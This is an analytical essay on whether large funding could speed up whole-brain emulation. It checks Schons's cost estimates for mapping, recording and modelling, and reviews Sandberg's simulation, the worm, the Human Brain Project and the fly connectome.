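The 84-fold improvement looks too large. Schons describes the Wellcome estimate as about 100,000 person-years for a brain of 500 cubic millimetres. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 2,500 cubic micrometres an hour, so the new software would be about 27 times as fast. Proofreading a mouse brain would then cost roughly $260–780 million, instead of $80–250 million. This is still a huge saving, but most of that range exceeds the $200–300 million he gives for an entire first mouse connectome. His budget therefore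 depends on further improvements in the software.

Mapping would still have to become much cheaper to produce a human connectome. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm map published in 1986 to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, halving about every five years. Mouse neurons, which are larger and more complex, still cost about $1,000 each. If human neurons cost the same today, the price would have to fall 10,000-fold, to 10 cents per neuron, for a human connectome to cost $8.6 billion. That would take about 70 years at the historical rate. To reach 10 cents by the late 2040s, the price would have to halve about every 20 months. Automatic proofreading could make this possible, but the past trend alone gives little reason to expect it.

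### Recording activity

Extra equipment helps less with recording, because all of it has to observe the same living brain at the same time. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and microscopes can follow individual neurons only in a small region near the surface of a mammal's brain. A laboratory with ten times the money could record from ten times as many mice, but still from only 1–2% of each brain.

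According to Schons, researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second in the 1980s and can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second. That is a 20,000-fold increase in data per second, although he describes it as 1,000-fold. Recording all of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would require another 700-fold increase. If progress continued at the same rate, this would take about 26 years, or 38 years if the past increase was only 1,000-fold. Physical limits may end the trend before then, and Schons thinks that recording a whole human brain this way may be impossible.

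The report therefore proposes predicting neural activity from brain structure. A laboratory would record the neurons in a piece of tissue, map the same piece, and train software to predict the recordings from the map. With enough examples, the software might work on brains that nobody had recorded. Some evidence that this is possible comes from a 2021 study of mouse cortex, which found that the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, predicts its strength.

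Schons calls the approach speculative and suggests spending $50–100 million over two to ten years to test it. If it works, money would become much more useful, because researchers could use maps in place of many of the recordings they can't make, and mapping is easier to speed up. There would be no obvious route to a faithful emulation of a mouse, let alone a human, if it fails. Either result would help a funder decide whether to pay for thousands of microscopes.

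### Building a working model

Computers are fast enough to run models of small brains. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. Finding the right values for each neuron's properties is harder. A detailed model of one neuron can have 50,000 adjustable numbers, and many combinations of them may fit the same recording.

Money can help by paying for experiments in which researchers switch individual neurons on or off and see how the others respond. This reveals more about cause and effect than watching the neurons passively. The experiments are easy to divide among laboratories that work on different neurons or animals.

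It is less clear how to model learning. Synapses change over minutes, days and weeks, and the changes depend on hormones, sleep and other influences that existing models mostly leave out. To work out the rules governing these changes, researchers would like to follow the same synapses in a living brain and measure their molecules over time. But the methods that show the most detail destroy the tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once.

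Schons's $100 million budget for an insect emulation shows how little is known about this part of the problem. It includes $25 million for recording 50 whole brains and $50 million for mapping them. Some of that work would also help explain how connections grow and disappear and how chemical signals alter the brain's activity. Schons considers both processes necessary for a faithful emulation and expects that understanding them will take further experiments, but he doesn't estimate their cost. The $100 million is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full estimate.

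Some of these experiments also depend on slow biological processes. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to label an important protein would have to start again with another brain. For this reason, a team would want to emulate a mouse and compare the emulation's behaviour with that of real mice before scanning a human brain.

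Suppose the last stage of a programme needed two three-month rounds of neuron growth, two four-month mouse tests, and four months of unavoidable work on a human brain. These steps must happen one after another, so they would take 18 months however much the funder spent. That is a small part of a 25-year programme, but it would be most of the remaining wait if automation made everything else very fast.

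### Sandberg's simulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) was an early attempt to combine these uncertainties into a date. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, generated 100,000 random scenarios. In each, a human emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

Each scenario has a random level of detail required for emulation, a random path for computing prices, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious research on scanning begins at a random time within the following 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years on average. The time for neuroscience varies much more, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to predict.

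He also repeated the simulation with a different set of historical data on computing prices.

| Result | Main data | Alternative data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Computing never good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Computing is the last obstacle | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience is the last obstacle | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning is the last obstacle | 8% | 17% |

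The median date hardly changes, but the obstacle most often overcome last does. Sandberg says readers should take his predictions with "a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses.

The budget in his simulation buys only computing power. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and scanning is ready in 2045, neuroscience in 2062 and affordable computing in 2070. With ten times the budget, the project could afford the computers in 2063, and the emulation would arrive then. With a hundred times the budget, it could afford them in about 2057 but would still have to wait until 2062 for neuroscience. In the 43% of scenarios where neuroscience or scanning is the last obstacle, a larger budget saves no time. It would, however, make emulation possible in some of the scenarios where computing otherwise never becomes cheap enough.

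These results don't rule out a benefit from research funding, because Sandberg did not connect the budget to the time that scanning or neuroscience takes. Money could also make serious research begin earlier. In the simulation, it begins an average of 15 years after the start. If a funder had started it immediately, scanning and neuroscience would both have been ready 15 years earlier on average. Emulation could then arrive many years sooner, but only in scenarios where computing is not the last obstacle.

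Computing now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2014. Schons estimates that a model of the human brain with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 of today's AI chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's range. The chips would be idle much of the time while data moved between them, and more realistic neurons could require many more chips. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, so rerunning Sandberg's simulation today would probably produce fewer scenarios in which computing was the last requirement to be met.

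### The worm

Critics of brain emulation often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers published a map of its nervous system, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but there is still no convincing emulation of the worm. Spending more money to emulate a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, may therefore seem pointless.

The worm's history shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. The original map showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how chemical signals change their behaviour. Recording the neurons' activity is also hard. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in worms that can't move and less than a third in worms that can. As a worm crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that existing tracking software can't follow. In total, researchers have tens of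 hours of recordings from 284 worms, according to Schons's guide.

Money has also been short. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, lists about 125 contributors after a decade. Its former leader, Steven Larson, said in 2021 that the project relied on other scientists' data and could not influence what they collected next. A well-funded institute could have chosen experiments to fill the gaps in its model, and might have developed better tracking software.

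The worm is good evidence that emulation requires much more than wiring. It is weak evidence that money can't help, because nobody has made a large attempt with recording, mapping and modelling under one management. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a complete worm programme among projects that would cost $10 million or more. If such a programme collected all the data its scientists asked for and still failed, that would suggest they were missing an important idea. If it succeeded, critics would lose their best example, at about 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar programme.

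### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with plans to spend about €1 billion over ten years. One of its leaders, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, hoped to simulate a whole human brain within that time. He had led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which began building digital models of rodent brain tissue in 2005. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without producing a simulation of a whole human brain.

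The project lacked the data it needed. Even now, researchers have mapped only about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in full detail, and most of that still needs proofreading. The Blue Brain team had to estimate most of the connections in its models with statistical rules. A larger computing budget could have made those models bigger, but not more accurate.

The Human Brain Project was poorly organised, which makes its results harder to interpret. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and management. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools, data and computing services. Schons credits it with useful results, although several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Since much of the money paid for things other than emulation, the outcome doesn't show what €600 million of well-directed work on emulation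 could have achieved.

The fruit fly connectome project resembled the more successful crash programmes in that the researchers knew exactly what they had to map and could measure how much was left. Schons puts the cost at about $214 per neuron, or around $30 million for 140,000 neurons. Proofreading took about 33 person-years. The researchers published the completed map in 2024, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model based on it the same year. When the group fed the model signals representing the taste of sugar, its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model does not learn or fly, and most of its neurons stayed silent during the test.

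### What would a billion dollars buy?

If the field spends $50 million a year, $1 billion equals 20 years of its funding, but at λ = 0.5 it would buy less than 20 years of extra progress towards human emulation. The table shows how much it would buy if other funding stayed constant, prices did not rise and nothing had to wait for a serial step.

| Period over which the funder spends $1 billion | Total effort compared with today | Extra progress by the end |
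|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 times | 4.6 years |
| 10 years | 3 times | 7.3 years |
| 20 years | Twice | 8.3 years |

Duplicated work alone would reduce the gain from 20 years to about five to eight years. The gain would be even smaller if other funders were already increasing their spending.

The field would also struggle to use the money quickly. Spending an extra $500 million a year at $200,000 per person would mean hiring 2,500 people. That is at least five times the number who now work directly on emulation, and half of the estimated 5,000 in the wider field. New laboratories take years to build, and many of the skills come only from long practice, so a donor's money might produce very little within five years.

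The money may also go to the wrong experiments. Funders can plan a mouse connectome in detail, but it may be of little use for emulation if it lacks molecular labels a model turns out to need. The unknown rules for how synapses change are probably more valuable, but researchers have much less idea how to find them. Nobody knows whether a model would need closer to a million measurements or a hundred million. If each cost $100, the total would be $100 million for a million measurements and $10 billion for a hundred million.

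Progress in AI could make early spending less valuable too. If AI systems took over most scientific work before human emulation was possible, they might quickly repeat or replace much of what people had done. A billion dollars that saved human researchers five years might save those systems only a few weeks. The products of physical work, such as microscopes, tissue samples and the results of slow experiments, would still be useful. This argument assumes that AI arrives first and can do the work. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps greatly, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on each other and on physical work with tissue.

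The report argues the opposite, that any funder entering such a small field could have an outsized effect. The logarithmic rule supports this if the problem is solvable. The report also sees a need for larger organisations, because existing laboratories usually specialise in one task and people who build models often can't get the recordings they want. Schons proposes putting recording, scanning and modelling in a single facility, which a collection of small grants could not build. He compares the fly connectome's roughly 300 contributors with the thousands who worked on the Human Genome Project. But the report also aims to attract talent and funding to the field, and Schons describes his budgets as illustrative.

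Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million but each further one only $50–75 million, because the laboratory would already own the microscopes. This partly answers the concern about scanning the wrong molecules, since a mistake in the first scan would waste some of the money but not most of it.

The disagreement matters less if a funder can spend the money in stages. Schons names three technical goals to reach before work starts on a human emulation: a faithful emulation of a small brain for about $100 million, automated proofreading for $5–50 million, and a test of whether structure predicts activity for $50–100 million. Together they would cost $155–250 million, at most a quarter of the billion. That total leaves out the cost of studying how synapses change, which could raise it considerably. A funder could still wait for the results before deciding whether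 to spend the rest on mice, and wouldn't have to hire 2,500 people in the meantime.
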